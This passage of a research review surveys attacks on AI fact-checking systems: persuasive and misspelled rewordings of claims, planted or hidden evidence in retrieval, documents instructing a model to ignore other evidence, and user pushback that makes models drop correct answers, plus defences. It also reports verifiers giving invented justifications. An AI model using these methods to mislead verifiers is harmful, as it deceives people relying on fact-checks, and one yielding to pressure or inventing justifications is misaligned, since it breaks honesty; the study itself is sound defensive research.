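| Words | "Yo-Yo Ma was born in the French capital" | Retrieval, if the page says only "Paris" |
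| Style | "So apparently Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris, who knew?" | Retrieval and verdict |
| Reasoning steps | "Yo-Yo Ma was born in the city where the Eiffel Tower stands" | Both, since the system needs two facts and has to combine them |

Thorne and colleagues' hand-written rules mainly reorder words, add common ones or negate the claim. They lowered the share of relevant evidence found by only about 5 to 6 percentage points in four of the five retrieval components. But the accuracy of two verdict models fell by 20 and 23 percentage points even when they received the correct evidence. Rewording claims in a conversational style can harm retrieval more. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, it reduced the share of relevant pages that a Wikipedia search tool found from 90% to 72.2%.

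Liu and colleagues found no common standard for testing such attacks. Researchers use different models, measures, and limits on how much text an attacker may change, so success rates from separate papers are hard to compare.

### Misspellings and other small edits

Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *FactEval*, applied 17 kinds of small edit to FEVER's test claims and left the evidence alone. They tested BERT after fine-tuning it on FEVER, and several general models without fine-tuning. The table shows the accuracy of BERT and of Mistral 7B with six worked examples in its prompt:

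| Edit | Fine-tuned BERT | Prompted Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 83.8% |
| Contractions ("didn't" for "did not") | 81.4% | 81.9% |
| Numbers written as words | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| Adjacent letters swapped | 71.9% | 74.6% |
| Look-alike characters, heavier setting | 70.9% | 69.7% |
| Digits for letters ("M3xican"), heavier setting | 48.7% | 43.0% |

BERT led by 10 points on the original claims and lost that lead after most edits. The two models differ in size and design, so the comparison does not show that fine-tuning caused BERT's larger drop.

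BERT scored between 81% and 82% after each of six mild edits, including synonyms and repeated words, which is 12 or 13 points lower than on the original claims. This is odd because many FEVER claims contain no contraction or number, so edits that change only those should barely matter. A factor common to all the altered test sets, such as how the researchers prepared them, may account for much of the drop. If so, swapping letters lowers BERT's score by about 10 points rather than 22.

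The type of error matters too. In Mamta and Cocarascu's examples of look-alike characters, models often changed their verdict from *supported* or *refuted* to *not enough information*, which usually does less harm than changing it to the opposite one.

### Persuasive wording

People who spread false claims are more likely to use rhetoric than misspellings. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a small language model rewrite claims using techniques from propaganda research, such as vague wording, slogans, repetition and appeals to popularity. Their verifiers were RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT), Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on ordinary claims from FEVER and FEVEROUS. FEVEROUS is a related dataset with longer claims and with evidence from tables and lists.

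The verifiers labelled each test claim true or false. These are their accuracies with gold evidence:

| Verifier and dataset | Original | Synonyms | Random persuasion technique | Worst of 15 techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 94.3% | 84.5% | 76.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama, FEVER | 90.3% | 81.5% | 76.1% | 12.7% |
| Mistral, FEVER | 91.4% | 83.3% | 76.0% | 15.0% |
| RoBERTa, FEVEROUS | 89.4% | 85.7% | 72.6% | 25.0% |
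| Llama, FEVEROUS | 85.0% | 82.1% | 76.5% | 35.4% |
| Mistral, FEVEROUS | 88.6% | 86.4% | 76.5% | 21.6% |

Synonym substitution did the most damage of six ordinary edits the researchers tried for comparison. A random persuasion technique did more damage in every case, causing drops of up to 17.9 points.

Most of the new errors were true claims that the verifier called false. On FEVER, rewording claims with a randomly chosen persuasion technique reversed RoBERTa's verdict on 39% of the true claims it had judged correctly. It did so on only 7% of the false ones, and those are the errors that would help someone spread a falsehood. Without evidence, the rates were 22% and 31%, so gold evidence makes a verifier much better at catching persuasive falsehoods but worse at accepting persuasive truths. With only two labels, the verifier may have to call a claim false whenever the evidence does not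 fully support it. Evidence about a hit song, for example, is unlikely to mention that "everyone is celebrating" it.

Vague wording was the best way to get a false claim past a verifier with gold evidence, with a success rate of 38% on FEVER and 15% on FEVEROUS. On FEVER, it also lowered by 53 points the share of gold evidence that a standard keyword search returned in its top five results, compared with 17 points for the average technique. A search method that compares meanings was more robust, but vague wording still lowered its share by 42 points. Attacks on someone's reputation and changes of subject almost never got a false claim past a verifier with gold evidence.

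### What the worst of 15 measures

In the last column of the table, the attacker tries all 15 versions of a claim on the verifier and keeps the most effective one. A single success is enough. If each version worked with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^{15}.$$

With $p = 0.07$, RoBERTa's rate for false FEVER claims, this gives 66%, compared with a measured rate of 76%. A weakness that appears in about one attempt in 14 is therefore enough to cause most of the collapse in accuracy, which would continue if the attacker had more versions to choose from. The worst-case figure applies to an attacker who can query the verifier freely, while the random-technique column is a better guide for a persuasive post by someone who has never seen the verifier.

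Leite and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning was to blame, by running the same Llama model without it:

| Test | Llama | Original | Random technique | Worst of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, gold evidence | Fine-tuned | 90.3% | 76.1% | 12.7% |
| | Untrained | 89.3% | 77.1% | 15.3% |
| FEVEROUS, gold evidence | Fine-tuned | 85.0% | 76.5% | 35.4% |
| | Untrained | 78.2% | 69.1% | 14.6% |
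| FEVER, claim only | Fine-tuned | 82.8% | 62.3% | 1.0% |
| | Untrained | 75.3% | 59.9% | 18.2% |

When models were given evidence, fine-tuning made the performance drop from a randomly chosen rewording technique 2.0 points larger on FEVER and 0.6 points smaller on FEVEROUS, so it does not explain their weakness to rewording. Without evidence, fine-tuning increased the drop by about 5 points on both datasets, and in the worst case on FEVER it left almost no correct verdicts. This fits with models learning from FEVER to judge claims by their wording alone, which makes them easier to fool by rewording.

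### Systems that search the web

*DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on three complete fact-checking systems, in which a general language model interprets the claim, searches the web and gives a verdict. The attack program rewords a claim over several rounds while testing it on a stand-in fact-checker. Some edits make the claim harder to search for, while others complicate the sentence or add reasoning steps. The researchers then gave the finished claims to the three systems.

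The test used 1,642 claims, split almost evenly between true and false:

| System | Original claims | Character edits | Claims from the attack program |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 69.1–73.4% | 61.9% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 55.2–59.7% | 51.1% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 70.6–73.1% | 53.7% |

DEFAME and LEMMA scored close to 50%, as guessing would. The table omits HiSS's result for one character edit, replacing letters with digits. HiSS refused to judge many of the claims edited this way, and Ou and colleagues noted that people also find them hard to read, so the edit is barely a valid attack.

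The stand-in fact-checker's score fell from 90.5% to 57.4%, but the original score was inflated because the fact-checker often found published fact-checks containing the exact claim and a verdict. Rewording makes those pages harder to find, which may explain part of the drop. The stand-in and the attack program both used versions of GPT-4o, which is far behind the best models of late 2026, so the size of the effect may be quite different on current systems.

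### When the claim itself changes

Both studies checked that their rewordings were valid, but the checks are weakest where the reported effects are largest.

Leite and colleagues started with 23 techniques for rewording claims. An annotator judged 30 rewordings per technique against the gold evidence, and the researchers dropped the eight techniques that kept the original verdict in 80% of cases or fewer. For the remaining 15, the verdict stayed the same in 90.2% of cases, the evidence no longer settled the claim in 8.2%, and the verdict reversed in 1.6%.

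If the sample is representative, invalid claims can explain at most half of RoBERTa's drop in accuracy on FEVER from a random technique. Even if RoBERTa got every invalid claim wrong, its accuracy on the valid ones would be $0.764 / 0.902$, or about 85%, which is more than 9 points below its original 94.3%.

The worst-of-15 figure has no such safeguard. If about one version in ten is invalid, at least one of a claim's 15 versions will be invalid roughly 79% of the time, again assuming independence. The annotator checked versions chosen at random, whereas the attacker keeps whichever version the verifier gets wrong.

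Some of the published examples are doubtful. One rewording of a false claim about how long the Malaysian plover's eggs take to hatch replaces the bird's name with "the species" and "50 days" with about a month and a half. Only a reader who has the gold evidence, as an annotator does, can work out which bird this means. Thorne and colleagues counted claims as invalid when a pronoun had replaced a name, for much the same reason. Another example starts from a labelling error. The dataset marks as false the claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record, although the accompanying evidence calls it exactly that, so the verifier was correct when it switched to "true" after the rewording.

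Neither study included claims whose correct label is *not enough information*. That label is often correct for a claim that has become too vague to check, but the verifiers of Leite and colleagues could not assign it. If a true claim becomes vague and the verifier labels it "false", the attack therefore counts as successful, even though neither of the verifier's two labels is correct.

While the program was rewording claims, Ou and colleagues applied strict automatic checks, including that the old and new claims imply each other. For the final count, they required only that the two be reasonably similar and not contradict each other, and people reviewed the claims that had failed the stricter test. "Yo-Yo Ma was born in France" does not contradict "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Lyon", so rejecting that change could depend entirely on the reviewer. In a separate run without the meaning check during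 rewording, the program changed 43.3% of verdicts, but only 23.1% of claims counted as valid successes, because nearly half of the changed verdicts came from claims whose meaning had drifted too far.

Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, made this the subject of a whole study. Their method splits a claim into a subject, a relation, an object and any details that affect its truth, such as dates and quantities. It then tests whether each part still follows from the reworded claim. The validity-aware attack success rate (VASR) counts only attacks that pass:

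$$\text{VASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x'_i, E_i) \neq y_i\big] \cdot h(x_i, x'_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of claims the verifier judged correctly before the attack, and $h$ is 1 if the rewording $x'_i$ preserves the original claim $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. Unlike potency, this measure evaluates validity and success on the same claim.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B reword 400 refuted FEVER claims in five ways, and tested the results on two verifiers fine-tuned on FEVER. The table gives some of the results, including what is left of the ASR after an ordinary filter that removes rewordings too dissimilar from the original:

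| Rewording | Written by | Verifier | ASR | After similarity filter | VASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details left out | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | 78.4% | 32.0% | 0.3% |
| Details left out | GPT-4.1 | Gemma-7B | 41.1% | 40.3% | 2.1% |
| More complex claim | Mistral-7B | BERT | 90.0% | 60.7% | 15.1% |
| More complex claim | GPT-4.1 | BERT | 57.1% | 55.3% | 51.7% |
| More complex claim | GPT-4.1 | Gemma-7B | 8.0% | 8.0% | 7.5% |

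In the first row, 294 of 375 attacks changed the verdict and only one was valid. This is an extreme case, since leaving out the details that make a claim false will almost certainly change its meaning. But the similarity filter would have kept many of these invalid attacks, including nearly all of those by GPT-4.1, because a sentence's meaning can change completely while most of its words stay the same.

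The rows for GPT-4.1's more complex claims show that valid attacks exist and that they fooled BERT about half the time. Gemma-7B was much harder to fool, with a VASR below 9% for every combination of attack and writer. The researchers also took 40 successful but invalid attacks and had GPT-4.1 restore the original claim in each. All 40 then passed the validity test, but only nine still fooled the verifier, seven of them against BERT.

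The validity test agreed with human annotators on 87.5% of a sample of 400 rewordings, but the annotators judged about 19% of the claims it accepted to be invalid, so VASR may still be somewhat too high. Cen and colleagues also tested only refuted claims and did not use the persuasion techniques. Their results therefore cannot show how many of the true claims that verifiers rejected in the persuasion study were still valid.

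### Training on reworded claims

The most common defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked claims with their correct labels to the training data. Mamta and Cocarascu tried this with BERT on the edits that had worked best:

| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Digits for letters, lighter setting | 51.7% | 79.0% |
| Phonetic misspellings, heavier setting | 64.0% | 78.6% |
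| Look-alike characters, heavier setting | 70.9% | 75.9% |
| Adjacent letters swapped | 71.9% | 71.9% |

Accuracy on unaltered claims fell by no more than about one point. For digits, the score after training is close to the 81% that BERT scored after even the mildest edits, so the training removed most of the harm specific to that attack. It didn't help with swapped letters, probably because random swaps can misspell the same word in many ways, whereas the first three edits follow a fixed dictionary that a model can learn.

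Putting attacked examples in the prompt of a model that wasn't fine-tuned had mixed effects. With six attacked and six ordinary examples, Mistral improved from 51.7% to 64.2% on the lighter digit attack but dropped from 78.5% to 74.3% on claims with an extra letter.

Edits to meaning are a harder test. In *AdvERSEM*, Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein (2025) turned each claim into a graph of who did what to whom, edited the graph and had GPT-4o turn it back into a sentence. Some edits, such as adding a source or shifting the focus, keep the correct verdict, while others, such as inserting "hardly", reverse it. Dhole et al. fine-tuned verifiers on FEVER 2.0, a later set of claims designed to fool fact-checkers, with and without the edited claims. On 200 hand-checked claims, training with the edited claims raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 79.3% to 86.4% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 74.9% to 77.9%.

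Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes lowered accuracy. On claims reversed by a word such as "hardly" or "barely", GPT-4o-mini scored 70% before fine-tuning, 55% after training on FEVER 2.0 alone and 80% with the edited claims added. There were only 20 claims of this type, so these scores correspond to 14, 11 and 16 correct verdicts.

The benefit partly carried over to another dataset. GPT-4o-mini trained on FEVER 2.0 scored 62.1% on edited claims from AVeriTeC, and 67.4% when its training data included edited claims. The AVeriTeC claims were new to the model, but it had already trained on most of the kinds of edit. GPT-4o checked the labels automatically, and in a sample it agreed with human annotators on 23 of 24 edits meant to keep the verdict but on only 13 of 33 meant to reverse it. Because the edited AVeriTeC claims also had automatic labels, some of the gain may come from learning patterns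 in GPT-4o's labelling.

It is much less certain whether adversarial training protects against unfamiliar attacks. The clearest sign that it does is that adding VitaminC to the training data also helped with claims written to fool FEVER models. Learning to compare a claim closely with its evidence should help against many attacks, unlike learning that "3" can stand for "e", which helps against only one.

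There are no test results for any defence against the two strongest attacks described here. Ou and colleagues suggested fine-tuning on pairs of original and reworded claims and checking a system's search queries, but tried neither. Leite and colleagues left defences to later work and warned that training on persuasive claims might not restore the lost accuracy. Such training would also need a third label for claims that the rewording had made too vague to check, because otherwise it would teach the verifier to give firm verdicts on them.

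## Planted evidence and user pressure

Someone who wants a wrong verdict on the claim "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Lyon" can leave the wording alone and change what the model reads alongside it. They might publish a false page for a verifier to retrieve as evidence, or insist to an answering model that Lyon is right. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model changes its answer to agree with a user who has given no good reason.

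### How false documents reach a verifier

Many current systems turn the claim and every stored passage into vectors and give the verifier the passages closest to the claim. This step selects for relevance and doesn't check whether the passages are true. A planted passage therefore has to be similar enough to the claim to be retrieved and convincing enough to change the verdict.

A few planted passages can crowd out genuine ones, because they address the exact claim being checked and most genuine passages don't. In an experiment in *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), planted passages made up about 1% of the evidence stored for each claim, or roughly eight passages, but 65% of what one fact-checker retrieved.

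Training does little to prepare a verifier for planted evidence. Because FEVER's labels depend only on the evidence, a verifier scores well by following its evidence and gains nothing by doubting a passage. A verifier trained on VitaminC would presumably follow a skilfully altered passage too. By FEVER's definition, *supported* may even be the right label once the collection contains a page that supports the claim. The label is wrong only if the verifier is also supposed to judge the source, which FEVER does not train it to do.

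### The first experiments

Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, used Grover, a language model that writes news articles, to produce ten fake articles for each FEVER claim. They added these to the Wikipedia evidence of three verifiers and tested claims labelled *refuted* or *not enough information*:

| Verifier | Correct label | Original evidence | Fake articles added | Only fake articles |
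|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorefBERT | Refuted | 74.0% | 39.6% | 27.1% |
| | Not enough information | 72.1% | 17.5% | 15.3% |
| KGAT | Refuted | 72.5% | 42.5% | 31.5% |
| | Not enough information | 69.0% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| MLA | Refuted | 78.7% | 71.8% | 29.8% |
| | Not enough information | 73.1% | 31.9% | 28.3% |

Planted evidence most easily changed the models' verdicts on claims labelled *not enough information*. A refuted claim has a genuine passage that contradicts it, while for these claims the planted passage may be the only one that addresses the point. The last column supports this explanation for MLA, whose accuracy on refuted claims without the genuine evidence fell almost to its level on *not enough information* claims. For CorefBERT and KGAT, a gap remained. Du and colleagues think the models had learned enough about the world before fine-tuning to identify some false claims as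 implausible.

When the researchers replaced the planted sentences with random ones from Wikipedia, accuracy fell by only about 7 points, so the damage came mainly from the content of the fake articles. Ordinary web articles on the same topics lowered accuracy by about 3 points. But Grover received the exact wording of each claim and copied it in about 20% of cases, which a campaign that doesn't know the claim in advance could not do.

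Abdelnabi and Fritz (2023), in *Fact-Saboteurs*, distinguished between planting false evidence and hiding true evidence, and tested both on KGAT. To hide evidence, they replaced genuine sentences with paraphrases that were still true but left out the detail that settled the claim. Accuracy on supported claims fell from 89.0% to 51.0%, and most of the changed verdicts became *not enough information*. The attack had almost no effect if the original sentence stayed in the collection.

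Planting evidence rewritten to agree with a false claim lowered accuracy on refuted claims from 71.2% to 51.2%, even with the original evidence still present. Accuracy fell to 38.4% when a second model picked the most convincing version. Also removing the original sentence made little difference.

Getting true claims labeled *refuted* was much harder. In one case, the system retrieved three planted sentences that credited a film to the wrong studio, along with the genuine one, and KGAT still labeled the true claim *supported*. Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that the model looks for any sentence that agrees with the claim and ignores those that contradict it, so the result may not show robustness. This would also explain why planted evidence changes the verdict on false claims more easily than on true ones. They point out that the training data for these models contained no contradictory evidence.

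### Newer fact-checkers

More recent systems use a general language model as an agent that breaks a claim into smaller questions and searches for each one separately. He and colleagues attacked two of them, DEFAME and InFact, along with a simple system that searches only for the claim itself. The table shows how often the attack turned a correct verdict into its opposite:

| System | Earlier attack, 1% planted | Earlier attack, 8% planted | New attack, 1% planted | New attack, 8% planted |
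|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 42.4% | 57.4% | 43.4% | 65.7% |
| DEFAME | 33.5% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 63.6% |
| InFact | 35.8% | 45.3% | 46.0% | 59.9% |

Splitting the claim into smaller questions protects against the earlier attack, because text written about the whole claim doesn't answer those questions. The new attack plants text for the smaller questions, which removes most of the protection. It also uses the explanations that fact-checkers publish with their verdicts, which show what evidence mattered. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

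Stronger models have the same weakness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, gave each verifier three documents per claim and replaced none, one, two or all of them with misleading versions. The test has 638 claims and six labels, from *true* to *false* plus *uncertain*. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which judged the claim either in one step or through STEEL, a method that assesses the evidence in several stages:

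| Misleading documents | Method | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real documents with key facts altered | One step | 50.2% | 38.7% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| | STEEL | 53.9% | 32.9% | 17.1% | 6.3% |
| Documents telling the model to ignore other evidence | One step | 50.2% | 40.9% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| | STEEL | 53.9% | 52.5% | 53.3% | 42.8% |

STEEL was good at resisting planted instructions but worse than a single judgment at spotting altered facts, so passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing the other. Some of the drop in score comes from missing evidence, since each misleading document replaces a genuine one. Exact-match scoring is also strict. With partial credit for nearby labels, one altered document lowered GPT-5.4's one-step score from 77.2 to 69.8.

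Misleading evidence can make smaller models fail on most claims. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, edited the gold evidence for 190 claims to make it misleading. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in English dropped from 80.0% to 16.8%, and the drop was larger in languages with less training data.

### When the user insists

An answering model can face similar pressure without a false document. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, first asked four small open models a question. If the answer was correct, a simulated user named a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the answer was wrong, the user supplied a passage supporting the right one, presented either as a reference note or as the user's own opinion.

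| Model | Correct answers dropped, PopQA | Correct answers dropped, EX-FEVER | Correct answers dropped, all four datasets | Wrong answers fixed by a note | Fixed by the same text as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1% | 91.2% | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 96.8% | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.2% | 96.4% | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.1% | 35.9% | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

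PopQA has questions about lesser-known people and things, and EX-FEVER has claims to verify. On EX-FEVER, three of the four models changed nearly all of their correct verdicts when a user disagreed.

Pushback can also prompt a model to correct a mistake, but this seems to be rarer. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, but from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5% and 14.0%. The comparison is a little unfair, because any change to a right answer is an error, while a wrong answer can be corrected in only one way. Still, at the first model's rates, a model that started with 80 of 100 answers right would have at most about 49 right after a user challenged every answer.

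Large commercial models vary more. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed the same conversations with and without the user's objection and counted only the difference, since models sometimes change their answers when asked again. Most of their questions were moral judgements with no agreed answer, but six models also did arithmetic problems. A fairly confident wrong opinion made Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, change its answer about 70 percentage points more often, and it dropped correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation instead, and pushback reversed its wrong answers 51 points more often than its correct ones. A single rate of changed answers would count both behaviours as sycophancy.

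The wording of the objection also has a large effect. On the moral questions, Huang and Zhang found almost no relation between how readily a model changed its answers when the user stated an opposing view and how readily it did so when the user merely challenged the answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" reversed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. The paper also reports that phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes the measured rate, so results for leading questions and flat contradictions are not interchangeable.

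Claimed authority is harder to classify, because expert opinion is a kind of evidence. In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026), one simulated user says that leading climate scientists disagree with the model's correct answer. If true, this would be a good reason to reconsider, but the model cannot check it.

There seems to be no direct test of whether factuality tuning helps models resist user pressure. The method of Tian and colleagues ranks answers to a single prompt, so its training pairs don't include a user who objects. The tuning might still help indirectly. On moral questions, pushback had an effect about 40 points larger when the model's own answers had been split than when they had all agreed. If the same is true of factual questions, a model that knows more should give in less. But models can give in even when they know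 the answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested only questions that three models answered correctly even after the answer options were swapped. Wrong opinions still reversed some of these answers, and several rounds of disagreement reversed more of them than a single round did.

### When a new document should change the verdict

Suppose the claim is "The Riverside Museum has closed permanently", and a new article on a local news site reports the closure. Whether the verdict should change depends on the other evidence. By Bayes' rule,

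$$\frac{P(\text{closed} \mid \text{article})}{P(\text{open} \mid \text{article})} = \frac{P(\text{closed})}{P(\text{open})} \times \frac{P(\text{article} \mid \text{closed})}{P(\text{article} \mid \text{open})}.$$

Say such an article is 20 times as likely to appear if the museum has closed as if it hasn't.

In the first case, the only other evidence is a two-year-old visitor guide, and the odds that the museum has closed are 1 to 4. The article raises the odds to 5 to 1, a probability of 83%, so the verdict should change from *not enough information* to *supported*.

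In the second case, the museum's website lists events for this evening, and the city council denied the closure yesterday. The odds of a closure start at 1 to 400 and rise only to 1 to 20, about 5%, so the verdict should stay *refuted*.

The factor of 20 depends on the news site being honest. Someone spreading a false rumour would publish the article whether or not the museum had closed, so the factor would be close to 1 and neither verdict should change. Ten copies of one article provide little more evidence than the original, and a user who says "it's closed" three times adds almost no evidence after the first.

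*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) turns part of this into two conditions. Write $\pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q)$ for the model's distribution over answers, given pressure $P$, context $C$ and question $Q$. The model should satisfy

$$\pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q) = \pi(\cdot \mid \varnothing, C, Q) \quad\text{and}\quad \pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid P, C', Q),$$

where $\varnothing$ means no pressure and $C'$ is a different context. The first condition says that pressure alone changes nothing, and the second that evidence does. A model that never changes its mind passes the first and fails the second. However, the second condition requires only some change, so a model that believes every planted document meets both.

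Many models also change their answers too little when the evidence changes. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) found that verifiers often kept the same verdict after researchers removed the evidence for it, and gave an invented justification or none. Such a verifier might do well against planted documents because it doesn't use documents much, but it would also miss the museum's closure in the first case. A model can also appear robust by overcorrecting. In *BeliefScope* (2026), an instruction to resist pressure made a Gemma model move away from the user's view. This improved its score for not following the user, even though its answers now changed more under pressure.

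Benchmarks differ on which behaviour counts as correct. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) gives models a passage that contradicts a true answer and counts keeping that answer as stubbornness. Wang and colleagues count the same response to an altered document as a success. Both choices are reasonable, since the first benchmark tests whether a model uses its context and the second tests whether it can be misled. But a model trained to do well on the first may do worse on the second.

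### Defences and their costs

The example suggests weighing each document by its source. Abdelnabi and Fritz recommended using several independent sources, as journalists do, and telling the verifier where each passage came from, but they tested neither. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, treats judging whether evidence is trustworthy and judging whether it is relevant as separate defences. Discounting a source that is right can leave errors uncorrected. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, the share of errors that models corrected fell by 7 to 15 percentage points when a true passage was presented as the user's opinion.

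Other defences filter the retrieved text. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, score each of 20 retrieved sentences on how much its meaning and vocabulary differ from those of the others, then discard the ten most suspicious. The filter caught 70% to 86% of planted sentences, though discarding ten at random would catch about half. On one dataset with six labels, planted evidence cut the verifier's F1 score from 0.271 to 0.140, and filtering raised it to 0.236. Without an attack, the filter changed scores by at most 0.012, which is within the variation between runs.

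This method assumes that planted sentences differ from most of the retrieved text. When they make up 65% of that text, as they did for DEFAME, the method may treat the genuine sentences as suspicious instead. He and colleagues tested a filter with nearly the opposite assumption, that planted passages are unusually similar to one another. It reduced the earlier attack's success rate against DEFAME from 33.5% to 10.0%, but the new attack uses more varied passages, and its success rate fell only from 42.4% to 26.0%. An attacker who knows which filter is in use could probably write text to get past it, though Qazi and colleagues did not test this.

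Cross-checking can be expensive. Wang and colleagues measured the number of tokens (the word pieces that models process) used per correct verdict. RAFTS builds arguments for and against the claim, and SAFE checks each fact separately. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Tokens per correct verdict, clean | Accuracy, one of three documents altered | Tokens per correct verdict, one altered |
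|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 52.7% | 2,000 | 39.2% | 3,290 |
| STEEL | 52.5% | 2,890 | 30.6% | 9,850 |
| RAFTS | 49.8% | 4,280 | 31.5% | 7,910 |
| SAFE | 46.2% | 8,430 | 27.1% | 16,320 |

The more elaborate methods cost more and were less accurate. But all four methods had the same three documents, so none could look for an independent source, and the main purpose of cross-checking is to find one. The experiment shows that more reasoning about contaminated evidence doesn't make up for the lack of better evidence.

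*Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) reports that training small models to resist pushback left their accuracy on ordinary science questions stable. Those questions don't test whether the models still accept valid corrections, and Ma and colleagues found that such training can make models less likely to do so. They used DPO to train models to keep correct answers under pressure. For Llama 3.1 8B on EX-FEVER, the rate of dropping correct answers fell by 32.9 points, but the rate of fixing wrong ones when given a reference note also fell, by 53.7 points. When they trained the model on both skills together, the first rate fell by 26.4 points and the second rose by 0.9. Across four models and four datasets, however, joint training failed to improve both skills in 7 of 16 cases. Qwen3, which had resisted pressure best, gave in more often on every dataset after training on pressure alone.

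The documents in these experiments always supported the right answer. Joint training therefore teaches a model to believe documents and distrust unsupported assertions, which doesn't help against a planted document. Verifiers would need training on both true and false documents, and the results from Qazi and colleagues unintentionally indicate how this can go wrong. They planted false evidence only in the training data and tested on clean evidence, so the drop from 0.271 to 0.140 reflects the effect of training on a careless mixture. The planted sentences were written to push towards a wrong label, and the verifier may have learned to use them as a clue to the right one, which would be useless on clean evidence. On a dataset with three labels, the loss was only about 0.04. The researchers did not test these verifiers on planted evidence, so it is unclear whether the training made them more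 resistant to it.

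## Ambiguous claims, underspecified questions and false premises

Some inputs cause a model to make errors even though nobody is trying to mislead it. The claim "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in the United Kingdom and false in the United States, so a verifier can find good evidence for either verdict. Question-answering models face the same difficulty with questions that have more than one right answer or none.

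### Kinds of unclear input

Six problems are easy to confuse, because a model may react to any of them by hesitating or by guessing:

| Problem | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Several readings | "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" (an anagram, or dyslexia) | Knowing which meaning the user intends |
| Vague term | "Paddy Power apologizes for tweet", when the company had said "It was a joke, and no offense was meant" | A decision on what counts as an apology |
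| Missing detail | "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" (Sterling Holloway in 1967, Scarlett Johansson in 2016) | The year of the film |
| False premise | "Why did Yo-Yo Ma give up the cello for the flute?" | Nothing, because the question itself is wrong |
| Conflicting sources | "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" | Weighing the sources, if anything |
| Lack of evidence | "No one died in the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse", checked against a passage about deaths in a blizzard | A better source |

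An ambiguous expression has more than one distinct meaning. In the first example, from *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026), mixing up letters can be a word game or a learning disability. A vague term has a single meaning with no sharp limit. Everyone knows what an apology is, but as Seo and colleagues point out, readers may differ on whether the betting company made one. A question can also lack a detail even if its wording is neither ambiguous nor vague. Every word is clear in the *Jungle Book* question from *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026), but there is more than one film with that title.

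A false premise is an untrue assumption in a question. A question that asks why Yo-Yo Ma gave up the cello has no correct "because" answer, since he never gave it up. Lack of evidence, by contrast, is a problem with the sources rather than the wording. In the bridge example from Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025), in *DIS2DIS*, the passage reports 145 deaths in a blizzard caused by the same weather system but leaves open whether anyone died on the bridge.

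These problems overlap. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos call the claim "The king of Cambodia does have power" vague, because "power" could mean political power, which the constitution denies him, or influence, but one could equally treat these as two separate meanings of the word. The question about the Middle Ages counts as a conflict between sources because Roman institutions collapsed while Islamic and Carolingian learning flourished, but a precise definition of "dark" would remove much of the conflict. The last column of the table matters more than the name of the problem for a system that has to respond.

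### Why "not enough information" does not cover them

FEVER's third label means that nothing in Wikipedia shows whether the claim is true or false. This fits the claim about the bridge but not the drinking-age claim, which Wikipedia both supports and refutes. The label also suggests looking for more evidence, but more evidence about British and American law would not help.

A formula that Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, take from earlier work makes the difference precise:

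$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y; C \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[H(Y \mid x, c)\big]$$

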